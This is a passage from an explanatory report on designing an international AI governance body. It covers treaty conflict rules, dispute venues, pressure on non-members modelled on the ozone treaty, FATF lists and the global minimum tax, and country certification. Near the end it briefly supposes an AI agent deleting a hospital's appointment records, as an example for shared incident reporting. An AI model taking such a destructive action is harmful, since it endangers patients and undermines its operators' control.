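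A standard may also measure the wrong thing. ISO's general approach to risk management concerns risks to an organisation's own objectives. A company could manage those well while selling a hiring program that harms applicants. Before adopting a standard, the AI body would need to check whose risks it covers. The body should also name a particular edition, as TRIPS does, and vote on whether to accept each new one. Voting is slower than accepting updates automatically, but automatic updates would let a standards committee change the treaty's effect without the consent of the treaty's members.

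### Deference without a legal duty

Institutions also defer to one another when no treaty requires it. Pratt (2018), in *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes*, defines deference as an organisation's acceptance of another's exercise of authority. In 2002, for example, the members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, a regional forum, announced that they were carrying out the UN Security Council's counterterrorism measures.

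Pratt studied more than 2,000 policy documents from organisations working on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. Pratt distinguished five kinds of reference to another organisation, from a passing mention to explicit acceptance of its authority. The study found 740 instances of deference in counterterrorism, 426 in intellectual property and 110 in election monitoring, over periods of 15 to 25 years.

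Organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to make rules on separate parts of their subject. Deference may have helped them divide the work, or they may have found it easy to defer because they had already specialised. Encouraging deference would improve coordination in the first case, but would only confirm an arrangement that already worked in the second.

Organisations with weaker members also tended to defer to those with more powerful ones, and Pratt's corrected results show this effect in all three versions of the analysis. An AI body that the United States or China declined to join would therefore probably defer to other organisations more often than they deferred to it. Deference was also more common when one organisation made binding rules and the other did technical work, but that result was statistically significant in only two versions.

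Pratt (2015), in *Regulatory Coordination and Division of Labor in International Regime Complexes*, gives some support to the idea of a central body. The paper found that organisations were more likely to coordinate their rules when they shared members and when one large, central organisation could act as a focal point. But highly institutionalised organisations were less likely to divide up the work, which Pratt attributes to their being less adaptable. A large AI secretariat might therefore align its rules well with those of other organisations but have trouble leaving subjects to them.

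Deference takes little effort, is flexible, and lets technical experts keep their role. But an institution can withdraw it at any time, and is most likely to do so when the stakes are high. Some of the counterterrorism examples are also weak evidence about voluntary cooperation, because Security Council decisions bind governments whether or not a regional forum endorses them.

### Where disputes go

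Knowing which rule prevails is of limited use if each side can find a tribunal that applies only the treaty it prefers. An exclusive-forum clause is meant to prevent this by sending disputes to one named venue. These clauses vary in strictness from treaty to treaty.

| Agreement | Rule on venue | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| WTO dispute rules, Article 23 | A member that wants redress for a breach of WTO law must use the WTO's procedure. | No one |
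| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, Article 282 | If the parties have already agreed on another procedure that leads to a binding decision, they use that one. | Both parties, in advance |
| USMCA, Article 31.3 | If a dispute also falls under another trade agreement, the complainant picks one venue and must then stay with it. | The complainant |

The WTO rule gives members certainty and discourages them from punishing each other without a ruling. The law of the sea rule preserves arrangements that governments have already made. The USMCA rule prevents a losing complainant from trying again elsewhere, but still lets it pick the venue where a precedent would be most useful. All of these rules work poorly for disputes that fall under treaties on different subjects, as three cases show.

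Chile stopped EU vessels from unloading swordfish in its ports because it believed they were depleting stocks in the neighbouring high seas. In 2000 the EU complained to the WTO that Chile was obstructing trade. Chile turned to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, arguing that the EU had failed to conserve the fish. Each had a proper claim in its chosen venue, but neither venue could decide the whole dispute. Contradictory rulings were possible until the two sides suspended both cases in 2001. They formally ended the cases in 2009 and 2010, so no judge ruled on how the trade and conservation rules fitted together.

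In the MOX Plant case, Ireland objected to a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. It brought one arbitration under a regional marine treaty, to obtain information about the plant, and another under the law of the sea convention, over pollution. Britain argued that under Article 282 of the convention the second case belonged elsewhere, partly because EU law covered similar obligations. In 2001 the law of the sea tribunal rejected this objection at a preliminary stage, reasoning that similar obligations in different treaties exist separately, so a dispute about one is not automatically a dispute about another.

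The arbitrators who took over the case were more cautious and suspended it in 2003 while the EU position remained unclear. The European Commission then sued Ireland. In 2006 the EU's highest court ruled that Ireland had breached EU law by taking the dispute outside the EU, because much of the law of the sea convention had become part of EU law. Ireland withdrew its claim. The EU's exclusive forum prevailed because its court could hold Ireland to account, but resolving this took almost five years and left the pollution complaint undecided.

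The soft drinks case shows what can happen when a government cannot use the venue it wants. Mexico believed the United States was denying its sugar the market access promised under NAFTA. By Mexico's account, the United States blocked the appointment of a NAFTA panel. In 2002 Mexico put a 20% tax on soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, which affected American corn syrup. The United States complained to the WTO, and Mexico asked the WTO panel to leave the matter to NAFTA.

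The panel refused, and in 2006 the Appellate Body agreed that the panel had no power to decline the case. Article 23 entitled the United States to a ruling on its WTO claim. Mexico lost and repealed the tax. The result was orderly from a WTO lawyer's point of view, but only one government got a ruling on its half of the dispute. The USMCA has since made it harder to block a panel by refusing to appoint its members.

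### When one regime dominates

A strong dispute system can affect other institutions without hearing a case against them. Environmental negotiators knew that a government could challenge their trade measures at the WTO and might win the right to retaliate. Few environmental treaties had anything comparable. Eckersley (2004), in *The Big Chill*, concluded that WTO agreements limited the scope and operation of environmental treaties, mostly in subtle ways. Cihon and colleagues drew on this study to present the WTO as evidence of what a powerful central body can do.

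The most detailed example comes from the biosafety talks, which collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 over how the protocol would relate to WTO rules. A UN environment official told Eckersley that several countries kept arguing that those rules "prevented this moving forward". Governments agreed on a text the following year, but Eckersley judged its trade restrictions weaker than they would have been without the WTO.

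The main opponents of tight restrictions were exporters of farm products, including the United States, Canada and Argentina. They had commercial reasons to oppose the restrictions anyway, so trade law may have given them a respectable argument more than a motive. Neumayer (2004) goes further in *The WTO and the Environment*, arguing that WTO rules had not deterred any environmental treaty and that national policymakers were to blame for the lack of ambition.

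The number of treaties with trade measures does not settle the disagreement. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* distinguishes 48 types of trade provision in 647 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015, and 28 of those types restrict trade. Negotiators clearly did not give up on such measures, but the count leaves out any they decided not to propose. The Cartagena talks are better evidence because people there objected openly on WTO grounds. The talks suggest that the WTO had a chilling effect, though one case cannot establish how large it was.

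Uncertainty alone may cause this effect. Stilwell and Tarasofsky (2001), in *Towards Coherent Environmental and Economic Governance*, warned that doubts about the law could chill new negotiations and hold back existing treaties even without a formal conflict. WTO judges had by then become more sympathetic to environmental trade restrictions. In a dispute over shrimp nets that killed sea turtles, they eventually accepted an American import restriction after the United States made it more flexible and tried to negotiate with the affected countries. But a government defending such a restriction still had to show that the measure qualified for an exception.

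The two sides also had unequal access to each other's meetings. WTO officials could attend environmental meetings by expressing an interest, but WTO members regularly kept the secretariats of environmental treaties out of WTO meetings, according to Eckersley. Environmental negotiators had to consider whether their texts complied with trade rules, while trade negotiators had no matching duty.

A central AI body could be the stronger or the weaker institution in this relationship. If it could authorise sanctions and a labour or human rights body could not, officials in those fields might avoid proposing AI rules that the AI body could strike down. If it had no sanctions, its own negotiators might censor themselves for fear of the WTO. In both cases the rules would look well coordinated because one side had stopped proposing what it wanted. A designer can reduce this risk by giving outside secretariats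 a right to attend meetings and comment, and by not always placing the burden of proof on the weaker institution.

### When one state blocks the court

The WTO's dispute system was powerful partly because a losing government could not veto a ruling. But member governments appointed the judges of its Appellate Body by consensus, so any one of them could block an appointment. The body had seven seats and needed three judges to hear a case. The United States blocked one reappointment in 2016 and all appointments from 2017, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers, treated their own decisions as precedent and missed deadlines. By 11 December 2019 only one judge remained. That judge's term ended in November 2020, and the Appellate Body still has no judges in 2026.

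WTO panels continue to hear cases, but a government that loses can appeal to an appeals body that cannot hear cases. WTO members cannot adopt the panel's report while an appeal is pending, so the report is not binding. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after the EU won a case against the Indonesian ban on nickel ore exports. The United States did the same a month later, after losing several cases about its steel and aluminium tariffs.

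Article 23 makes the problem worse because it still requires governments to bring complaints under WTO law to the WTO. To get around this, a group including the EU and China agreed in 2020 to arbitrate appeals among themselves. The arrangement now covers more than fifty WTO members, counting EU states separately, but not the United States. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate when an opponent blocks a dispute by appealing. Requiring governments to use a forum that opponents could block gave one of the WTO's largest members a reason to act alone, which the requirement was meant to prevent.

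Some of the American complaints were reasonable, and other governments shared some of them. But the appointment rule let one member stop the whole appeal system while it waited for reforms. An AI body would be especially vulnerable to this, because the countries most likely to lose cases about powerful models are also those it most needs as members.

### A model clause for an AI body

The following terms for the AI treaty in the earlier example deal with several of these failures. A lawyer would need to turn them into treaty language.

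1. **Priority.** Between members, this treaty's rules on safety-test records prevail over the trade provisions listed in Annex A, and over nothing else. Members must notify the other parties to those trade agreements.
2. **Non-members.** A non-member keeps its rights under other treaties. If those rights prevent a member from applying a rule to a company, the member must seek equivalent access to the records by another route.
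3. **Standards.** A member whose rule follows the edition of a standard named in Annex B does not have to justify it. A member may go further if it publishes a risk assessment. New editions count only after members approve them.
4. **Venue.** A member that objects to another member's rule on safety-test records must bring its whole complaint to this treaty's panel, which may apply the provisions in Annex A. It may go elsewhere only if the panel has not ruled within a year.
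5. **Appointments.** If a government does not name a panellist within 30 days, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague names one. If no one is available to hear an appeal, the panel's ruling is final.

Suppose Canada makes a Japanese company that sells tutoring software keep its test records on Canadian servers for ten years. Annex A lists the CPTPP article on local servers, and the standard in Annex B sets a two-year period. Japan objects to both the location and the length.

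Canada delays by not naming a panellist, so the Secretary-General names one after 30 days. The panel finds for Canada on location, because the AI treaty requires local servers and prevails over the CPTPP article. Canada and Japan may change the CPTPP's effect between themselves in this way if they do not affect other members' rights or undermine the agreement as a whole. On the length of time, Canada has exceeded the standard without publishing a risk assessment, so it must either produce one or accept two years.

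Japan could break its promise and take the question of location to a CPTPP panel as well. It could not defend itself by claiming, as Ireland tried to, that this was a separate dispute, because the clause defines the dispute by the Canadian rule and not by the treaty Japan invokes. But the CPTPP panel might hear the case anyway, as the WTO did in the soft drinks dispute. The AI panel could order Japan to compensate Canada for the breach but could not stop the other panel.

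A rival company from Singapore is a harder problem because it still has its rights under the CPTPP. Canada could argue that local servers serve a legitimate public policy objective and that nothing less restrictive would work. That argument would fail if inspectors could get the same records through a secure connection to a server in Singapore. Canada would then have to accept the connection for the Singaporean company while the Japanese company paid for local servers. If the difference in cost were large enough, the Japanese company might move its business to Singapore. A conflict clause between Canada and Japan could not take away Singapore's rights, so the two countries would have to persuade Singapore to join.

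## Making it costly to stay outside

Singapore would be hard to persuade to join because it gains from staying outside. Members could offer it lighter rules or more help. They could also reduce that gain with a non-party measure, which is a trade, financial or market-access restriction that members apply to those outside an agreement.

### Wide membership or strict rules

Stricter rules are harder to obey, so a stricter treaty will probably have fewer members. Cihon and colleagues call this the dilemma of breadth and depth, and illustrate it with the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Negotiators expected the US Senate to reject binding targets, so they settled for a system that the president could accept without the Senate, in which each country sets its own target and the others review it. Every other country got the weaker terms too. The United States then left in 2020, rejoined in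 2021 and left again in January 2026.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a central AI body would probably have to choose between strict rules and broad membership. The evidence from other treaties is a little more encouraging. Among more than 200 global environmental treaties, those with more specific obligations had fewer members, but those with monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. Treaties that offered assistance had substantially more members. These are correlations, and negotiators may include tough enforcement mainly where they expect little need for it. Still, the pattern suggests that governments object more to specific obligations than to monitoring and enforcement.

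One way to ease the trade-off is to divide a subject into separate treaties. Cihon and colleagues mention a proposal to do this for military AI, with treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use, so that powerful states could ratify at least some of them. This brings back the freedom to pick and choose that a central body was supposed to reduce. Another way is to start with a small group that accepts strict rules and let others join later, but outsiders need a reason to join.

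In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus examined why countries often have no reason to join a climate agreement. A country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions, while most of the benefit goes to others. If ten equal countries each consider only their own benefit, each makes a tenth of the effort that would be best for all ten. Two countries can do better by agreeing to consider each other's benefit as well. But each new member raises the effort required of every member, so a member saves more by leaving. In a simple version of the model, the only stable groups have two or three countries.

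Nordhaus then added a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside the group. A fairly low tariff sustained a large group as long as the agreed carbon price was no more than $50 a tonne. The model assumes that governments pursue only national economic welfare, but the result suggests that stricter rules require a larger penalty for staying outside.

AI safety poses a similar problem when the harm crosses borders. A country that tests whether its models can help with cyberattacks protects potential victims everywhere, but its own developers pay for the tests.

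### The ozone treaty's trade limits

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a treaty that combined penalties for outsiders with help for those who joined. Its trade limits came in stages:

1. From January 1990, members could not import the main ozone-destroying chemicals, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), from non-members.
2. From January 1993, they could not export those chemicals to non-members.
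3. In May 1992 a list of products containing the chemicals took effect, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers. Members that had not objected to the list had a year to ban imports of these products from non-members.
4. Members also had to decide whether they could restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics that manufacturers had cleaned with CFCs.

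UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty text published by the UN's environment programme, exempts a non-member from the import bans if the members determine that it complies fully with the rules and has submitted data to prove it. Members had added new chemicals through amendments that each government had to ratify separately, so a country could have joined the original treaty and ignored the amendments. The current text, a later version also published by UNEP, closes that gap by treating a country as a non-member for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted.

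South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, although it had good reasons to stay out. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the country's production of the controlled chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the protocol's trade limits threatened its access to American and European markets.

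A year later, an expert panel examined the fourth stage and found that detecting traces of the chemicals in finished goods would be very expensive, and impossible for electronics cleaned with CFCs. Members dropped the idea. Korea had joined partly under the threat of a restriction that turned out to be unworkable. The threat was useful while exporters could not rule it out, but if an AI body copied it, governments would know that the original restriction had been dropped as unworkable.

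Trade limits did not persuade the largest developing countries to join. India and China made their membership conditional on funding, and very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before members agreed in 1990 to create a fund. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. Once India and China joined, the market outside the treaty was much smaller, so the trade limits put more pressure on countries still outside. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

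The OECD concluded that the effects of the trade limits and the fund could not be separated. It found very few documented cases of companies moving production to escape the treaty, although smuggling became serious enough that members agreed in 1997 to license imports and exports. Industry also developed substitutes faster and more cheaply than expected. AI developers cannot count on a similar benefit, because a safety test adds work and may delay a product without giving them a new one to sell.

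CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, lets members trade with non-members that issue comparable permits. Wildlife traders exploited this rule by using non-members to make forbidden shipments look legal (de Anzizu, 2023, *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). Members responded by accepting a non-member's papers only if it had told the treaty's secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible for them. An AI body that accepted safety certificates from non-members would need a similar register to keep the certificates from being sold.

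### How the WTO removed the old agreement

Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had long been able to choose which of its newer rules to accept. Negotiations that ended in 1979 produced separate codes on subjects such as subsidies and technical standards, and many developing countries signed few of them. In the next round, which ended in 1994, negotiators put almost everything, including the patent rules, into the single package that created the WTO.

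That alone would not have forced anyone to accept. A country could have refused the package and kept its rights under the GATT of 1947, including the right to the same tariffs that the United States and Europe offered other members. According to the legal scholar Richard Steinberg, the United States and Europe closed off this choice by joining the WTO, whose rules included a new and legally separate GATT, and withdrawing from the old one, which ended their promises to countries outside the WTO.

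Suppose access to the American and European markets is worth 10 to a developing country. The new package costs it 6 in patent payments and other duties, and brings 2 in new benefits.

| | Value of refusing | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| Old GATT still in force | 10 | 10 + 2 - 6 = 6 |
| After the United States and Europe leave it | 0 | 10 + 2 - 6 = 6 |

The country refuses the package in the first case and joins in the second, although the package is no better. It ends up with 6 instead of the 10 it had before. In practice, it might have kept some access without a treaty, so refusing would have been worth more than 0, but few governments wanted to test this. Almost all of the GATT's 128 members had joined the WTO by early 1997.

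The move worked because the two leavers controlled the markets that everyone else needed, and because they had an old agreement they could leave. AI has no equivalent agreement. If governments withdrew from the OECD's AI principles, no outsider would lose a sale. A group of countries that controlled chips, cloud computing or the best models could make access to them part of a package. But companies already sell that access, so the group would be taking away something outsiders can now buy, and its own companies would lose the sales.

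### Lists that banks enforce

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, has about 40 members. It cannot fine anyone and relies on lists instead. Assessors from other countries examine a government's laws and how well it applies them. A government with serious gaps usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, the FATF may put it on a "grey list" and agree an action plan with it. The most serious cases go on a "black list", and the FATF calls on governments to apply extra checks or countermeasures to the countries on it. At the start of 2026, the black list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

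Much of the punishment comes from banks, which may ask more questions about payments to a listed country or stop handling them. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. The estimate is uncertain because a country is often listed when it has other problems that would worry investors.

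The lists seem to change laws. In 2000 and 2001, the FATF put 23 countries and territories, most of them non-members, on its first lists, and it had removed them all by 2006. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites figures showing that the share of countries complying with the FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but adds that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen. A government can pass a model law to get off a list and then do little to enforce it.

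The system is also more lenient with powerful countries. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but did not put it on a list. Banks lose little by avoiding Myanmar, but they could not avoid the United States because it issues the dollar.

An AI body could publish similar lists, but it would need someone to act on them. Banks check their customers because regulators fine them if they don't. Cloud providers, insurers and large buyers of software could enforce the AI body's lists in the same way if their own governments made them liable for dealing with listed countries.

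### The global minimum tax

More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country. The rules apply to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. They work even if a tax haven refuses to take part, because other governments can collect the shortfall.

Suppose a group makes a profit of 100 in a low-tax country and pays 5 there. The minimum is 15, so 10 is missing.

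1. The low-tax country can collect the 10 itself through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it does not, the country where the group has its parent company can collect the 10.
3. If that country does not act either, other countries where the group operates can divide the 10 among themselves.

The group pays 15 in each case. The low-tax country can no longer save the group money, and if it doesn't collect the extra 10 itself, another country will. This is a strong reason to take part, and several low-tax countries, including Ireland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, have introduced domestic top-up taxes. The actual rules exempt some profit in proportion to a group's payroll and physical assets, so a low-tax country can still offer a small tax advantage to a company that builds a factory there.

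The United States never adopted these rules. Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies, but dropped it in June 2025 after the other G7 governments agreed in principle to an exemption. In January 2026 the wider group of governments adopted a "side-by-side" arrangement. It exempts corporate groups with an American parent from the second and third steps for financial years beginning in 2026 or later, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum taxes.

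If the group in the example is American, only the low-tax country can collect the missing 10 under these rules, and it may choose not to. The American tax on foreign profits pools income from many countries, so high taxes in one can offset low taxes in another. A haven can therefore offer American groups a tax advantage again, and European and Japanese competitors have grounds to ask for the same treatment.

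Meanwhile, many developing countries have been pursuing tax reform outside the OECD. They objected that the OECD had led the earlier talks and that the rules favoured the rich countries where most parent companies are based. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 119 to 9, with 43 abstentions, to approve terms for negotiating a UN tax convention. The United States walked out of the first meeting in February 2025. The talks continued through 2026 and are due to finish in 2027. Governments plan to negotiate a protocol on taxing cross-border services, so the convention would not simply replace the minimum tax, but it does give them a second venue for deciding who may tax multinationals.

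The minimum tax has thus weakened in two ways, and a central AI body could expect the same. The most powerful outsider obtained an exemption while keeping its own system, and weaker states that disliked the deal took their complaints to another forum.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues applied the idea of conditional market access to AI. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and cover only civilian AI. It would be modelled partly on the FATF and on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping.

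1. **Standards.** Governments agree on minimum rules. In one version, each country would license AI companies, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and any model whose training takes more than 10²⁴ calculations. Many models now exceed that figure, which the proposal expected governments to adjust over time.
2. **Certification.** The organisation checks whether a country has put the rules into law and can enforce them. A country without enough inspectors can ask the organisation to monitor its companies.
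3. **Imports.** Certified countries refuse AI products if any part of the supply chain involves AI from an uncertified country.
4. **Exports.** They also refuse to sell advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. Existing export-control groups have a "no undercut" policy, which keeps a buyer whom one member has refused from shopping around among the others.
5. **A condition for certification.** In the stricter version, a country gets its certificate only if it writes both trade restrictions into its own law.

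The fifth step deals with a common weakness of treaties, which is that each member would rather leave it to the others to punish an outsider, because doing so usually hurts the government that does it. If the restrictions are already in every member's law, they apply unless a government makes the effort to remove them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch and could unravel if a key market left.

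National regulators would inspect their own developers, so an American company would not have to show its methods to Chinese inspectors, or a Chinese company to American ones. This makes the plan more acceptable than one based on international inspections. It also means the organisation would judge a country's regulator without seeing much of what the regulator sees.

The import step has the same problem as the ozone treaty's unworkable fourth stage. A carmaker might use an uncertified model to write part of its braking software, and nothing in the finished car would show that it had. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Developers also publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download, so an uncertified model may cross a border without an importer. Members could enforce a narrower rule against selling access to a named model, but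 that rule would not cover products that other companies had made with the model.

The export step is easier to enforce because few companies make advanced chips, but it depends on the governments that control those companies. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers, giving close allies almost unrestricted access to American AI chips and limiting access for most other countries. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, just before companies had to comply, and announced in December that it would allow sales of a more powerful chip to China. A treaty might have made the rule harder to abandon, but only if the United States had joined it.

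*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed participation among the key challenges for an organisation that sets AI standards, and suggested that sharing access to advanced systems might encourage countries to join. By 2026, Marwala was arguing in the United Nations University article on regulatory arbitrage that a single global regulator was unlikely to form, because governments see AI as a matter of sovereignty. Marwala would instead make market access depend on a "governance passport", an auditable record of how a developer trained, tested and monitors a model.

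A passport of this kind belongs to the product, so a careful developer could sell abroad even if its own government had no AI law. That is fairer to the developer, but it also removes the pressure the developer would otherwise put on its government to join.

### The EU AI Act's reach

The European Union already makes access to its market conditional on following its AI rules, without an international body. Its AI Act applies to a company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can also apply when only the system's output reaches the EU. For example, if a French employer hires a firm in Brazil to rank job applicants with AI, the firm may have to comply even though the software never leaves Brazil.

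A developer can avoid the EU AI Act by staying out of the EU market, which may be why some companies have delayed or withheld products there. For most breaches, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for using a banned practice is €35 million or 7%.

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in 2026 but not its reach. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Lawmakers pointed to delays in the technical standards that companies need to comply. Large European companies had also asked for a two-year pause, so even a big market can feel competitive pressure. The delay did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied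 to new models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026.

The Act also leaves a large gap by excluding systems that companies supply exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exclusions across the countries it examined. Governments often regulate those uses through unpublished documents, so when no rule is public, outsiders cannot tell whether one exists.

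The Act's main limitation for a central body is that it puts pressure on companies but hardly any on their governments. A country whose developers comply with EU law gains nothing extra by joining an international agreement. The body would have to offer members a further benefit, such as automatic acceptance of their safety tests, to make the size of the European market a reason for governments to join.

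### When avoiding the rules stops paying

A rough calculation shows how large the group of members has to be. Suppose a developer can save $200 million by basing itself outside the agreement and ignoring its rules. It earns $1 billion in profit worldwide, a share *m* of it from members' markets. Members discover the evasion with probability *q*, and if they do, they shut the developer out and it loses all its profit from their markets.

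The developer's expected loss in millions of dollars is *q* × *m* × 1,000. Evasion stops paying when this is more than 200.

| Chance of detection (*q*) | Share of profit that must come from members (*m*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 20% |
| 50% | More than 40% |
| 25% | More than 80% |
| 20% or less | No share is enough |

Better detection can therefore substitute for more members. A group with 30% of the market and an 80% detection rate puts $240 million at risk, compared with $180 million for a group with 60% of the market and a 30% detection rate. The second group would do better to pay for inspectors than to weaken its rules in the hope of attracting another member.

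Fines also help. Suppose the developer has revenue of $5 billion, and members can fine it 3% of that, or $150 million, as well as shutting it out. With a 50% chance of detection, members need to account for only 25% of its profit, instead of 40%, to deter it. The developer would risk losing $250 million in profit plus the $150 million fine, for an expected loss of $200 million. But members have to be able to collect the fine, which is difficult if the developer has no office or assets in their territory.

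The calculation also shows how an agreement could unravel. If members supply 45% of the developer's profit and detect half of all evasion, the developer's expected loss from evading is $225 million, so it will comply. If a country that supplies 10% of its profit then leaves, the expected loss falls to $175 million and the developer gains by evading. Its competitors in the remaining countries then ask for relief, which gives the next government a stronger reason to leave.

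The figures are invented, and real companies do not calculate this precisely. A developer that fears for its reputation or dislikes the risk of losing a market may comply at a lower expected loss than these figures suggest. Members may also hesitate to shut out a product that their hospitals and offices already use. In that case the developer will take the threat less seriously, however good the inspectors are.

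### States that host the leading developers

The same calculation is much less favourable when the developer's home country stays outside. Suppose the developer earns half its profit at home. Even if every other country joined, *m* could not exceed 50%, and members would have to detect more than 40% of evasion to deter it. The home government could also compensate the developer for lost sales, for example with public contracts.

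Governments also consider more than company profits. The United States and China regard advanced AI as a source of military and economic power, and a ban on civilian imports would not affect what their armed forces use. By joining, each would give up some freedom over a technology in which it leads, in exchange for access to markets where buyers mostly want its products anyway.

Members may also be unable to carry out the threat. Suppose the host country would lose 100 if members shut out its models. Members would avoid harm worth 80, but their own companies would lose 150 because they could no longer use the best models. The ban would leave members worse off by 70, and the host country can work this out too. It may also retaliate. The minimum tax faced a similar problem when other governments exempted American groups rather than risk a new tax on their own investors.

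Chips give members some leverage. Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are essential to the most advanced chips, so a group that included the Netherlands and Taiwan could hurt even the United States. But the United States designs most of those chips, supplies parts of the Dutch machines and sells Taiwan weapons for its defence, so neither government seems likely to join a boycott of American developers.

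The method is more promising against countries that might attract developers with light rules. These countries need foreign chips and customers, and they have few ways to retaliate. A certification system could stop developers from moving to them even if it could not bring in the United States or China. If one of those two joined, its own market would raise *m* for everyone else. The ozone treaty had this advantage from the start, because the United States, which then produced about a third of the world's CFCs, wanted controls.

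A designer who needs a leading AI state as a member therefore has to offer it something. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. The agreement could also start with risks that these countries already want to control, such as criminals or small groups using AI to make biological weapons. Either concession will make the rules less strict or less equal in exchange for wider membership.

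### Trade law and fairness

A ban on AI products from uncertified countries would conflict with the WTO's principle of equal treatment for all members. Trager and colleagues reply that governments may restrict trade to protect life or health, provided the restriction is not arbitrary or disguised protectionism. A restriction based on an international standard would also be easier to defend under the WTO's rules on technical barriers to trade.

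As with a demand for source code, the ban would still have to be necessary. WTO judges would weigh the importance of its purpose, how much it contributes to that purpose, its effect on trade and any less restrictive alternative. Country certification is weakest on the last point, because a developer in an uncertified country may have tested its model thoroughly, and members could check the model instead of banning it because of its origin.

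The ozone treaty's exemption for outsiders that comply suggests a solution, and de Anzizu advises treaty writers to make restrictions on non-members mirror those that members apply to each other. An AI agreement could let a developer from an uncertified country apply directly for approval, and the organisation would inspect it. To keep some pressure on the government, the developer could pay the full cost and renew its approval more often. The weaker supervision at home would have to justify those extra burdens, or they would become the discrimination the exemption was meant to avoid.

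Trager and colleagues also point to the exception for essential security interests, which appears to let each government judge what it needs. Since 2019, however, WTO panels have held that they can review such claims, and that the part of the exception most relevant here applies only during war or another emergency in international relations. The United States rejects that reading. A ban on chatbots that fail a routine test would be a poor case for settling that dispute.

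One objection is that such a system unfairly punishes countries for being poor. A government that could not afford to build an AI regulator would lose access to chips and markets, while the countries that wrote the rules would already comply. Many states had no part in the main AI initiatives outside the UN, so they could fairly say that the rules were written without them. The WTO example shows that countries may join an agreement that leaves them worse off if staying out would be even worse, and signing would then be poor evidence of consent.

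The organisation could ask less of countries where there is little to regulate. A state with no large data centres could qualify by passing a short law that requires anyone planning to build one to notify the organisation. If the organisation also did the monitoring itself, small governments would not have to pay for their own agency. Neither measure would give them a say in the rules, so they would need real votes on the standards as well as seats on the board.

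The other response is to offer poorer countries money and time, as the ozone treaty did before most developing countries joined. An AI agreement could fund regulators and access to computing, and delay the trade restrictions for several years. If the restrictions come first and the fund depends on later goodwill, poorer governments will have good reason to look for another forum, as they did over tax.

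## Keeping rules aligned once the body exists

Governments keep making rules after they join an AI body, so a treaty that fit their trade and privacy rules when they signed it may clash with new ones two years later. Conflict clauses and tribunals deal with clashes after they arise. A central body can prevent many of them through routine work, using six tools.

| Tool | What it prevents | Sign that it is failing |
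|---|---|---|
| Notice of draft rules to other bodies | A body adopts a rule before anyone has pointed out a conflict. | Other bodies comment, but the drafts never change. |
| Shared vocabulary and incident categories | Regulators record similar accidents in different ways and miss a pattern. | One accident has different severity ratings in two databases. |
| A lead agency for each issue | Two agencies write rival rules, or each waits for the other to act. | A company asks two agencies the same question and gets different answers. |
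| Joint inspections | Inspectors repeat each other's work, or a developer shows them different evidence. | Two teams visit the same site within weeks. |
| A common budget line | Agencies drop shared work when their own money runs short. | Agencies relabel existing projects as joint ones. |
| Scheduled review | An obsolete rule survives because nobody wants to reopen the treaty. | Each review repeats the last one's recommendations. |

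A requirement to give notice of new rules works best when there is a penalty for ignoring it. EU governments must send draft technical regulations, including many rules for online services, to the European Commission, and usually wait three months so that other members can object. In 1996 the EU's highest court ruled that national courts must refuse to apply a technical regulation if the government did not notify the Commission of it. An AI body probably could not copy that penalty, because few countries let an international rule override their own law. It could instead put unannounced rules at a disadvantage in disputes, for example by making the government prove that its rule does not conflict with the treaty.

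Shared incident categories matter because one event can fall under several regulators. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records, and staff restore them from a backup before any patient is harmed. A safety institute might log a near miss, a privacy regulator a data loss and a health regulator a faulty product. Someone searching one database for similar cases would miss most of them. A shared form could record the cause, the actual harm and the potential harm separately, while letting each regulator keep its own legal categories.

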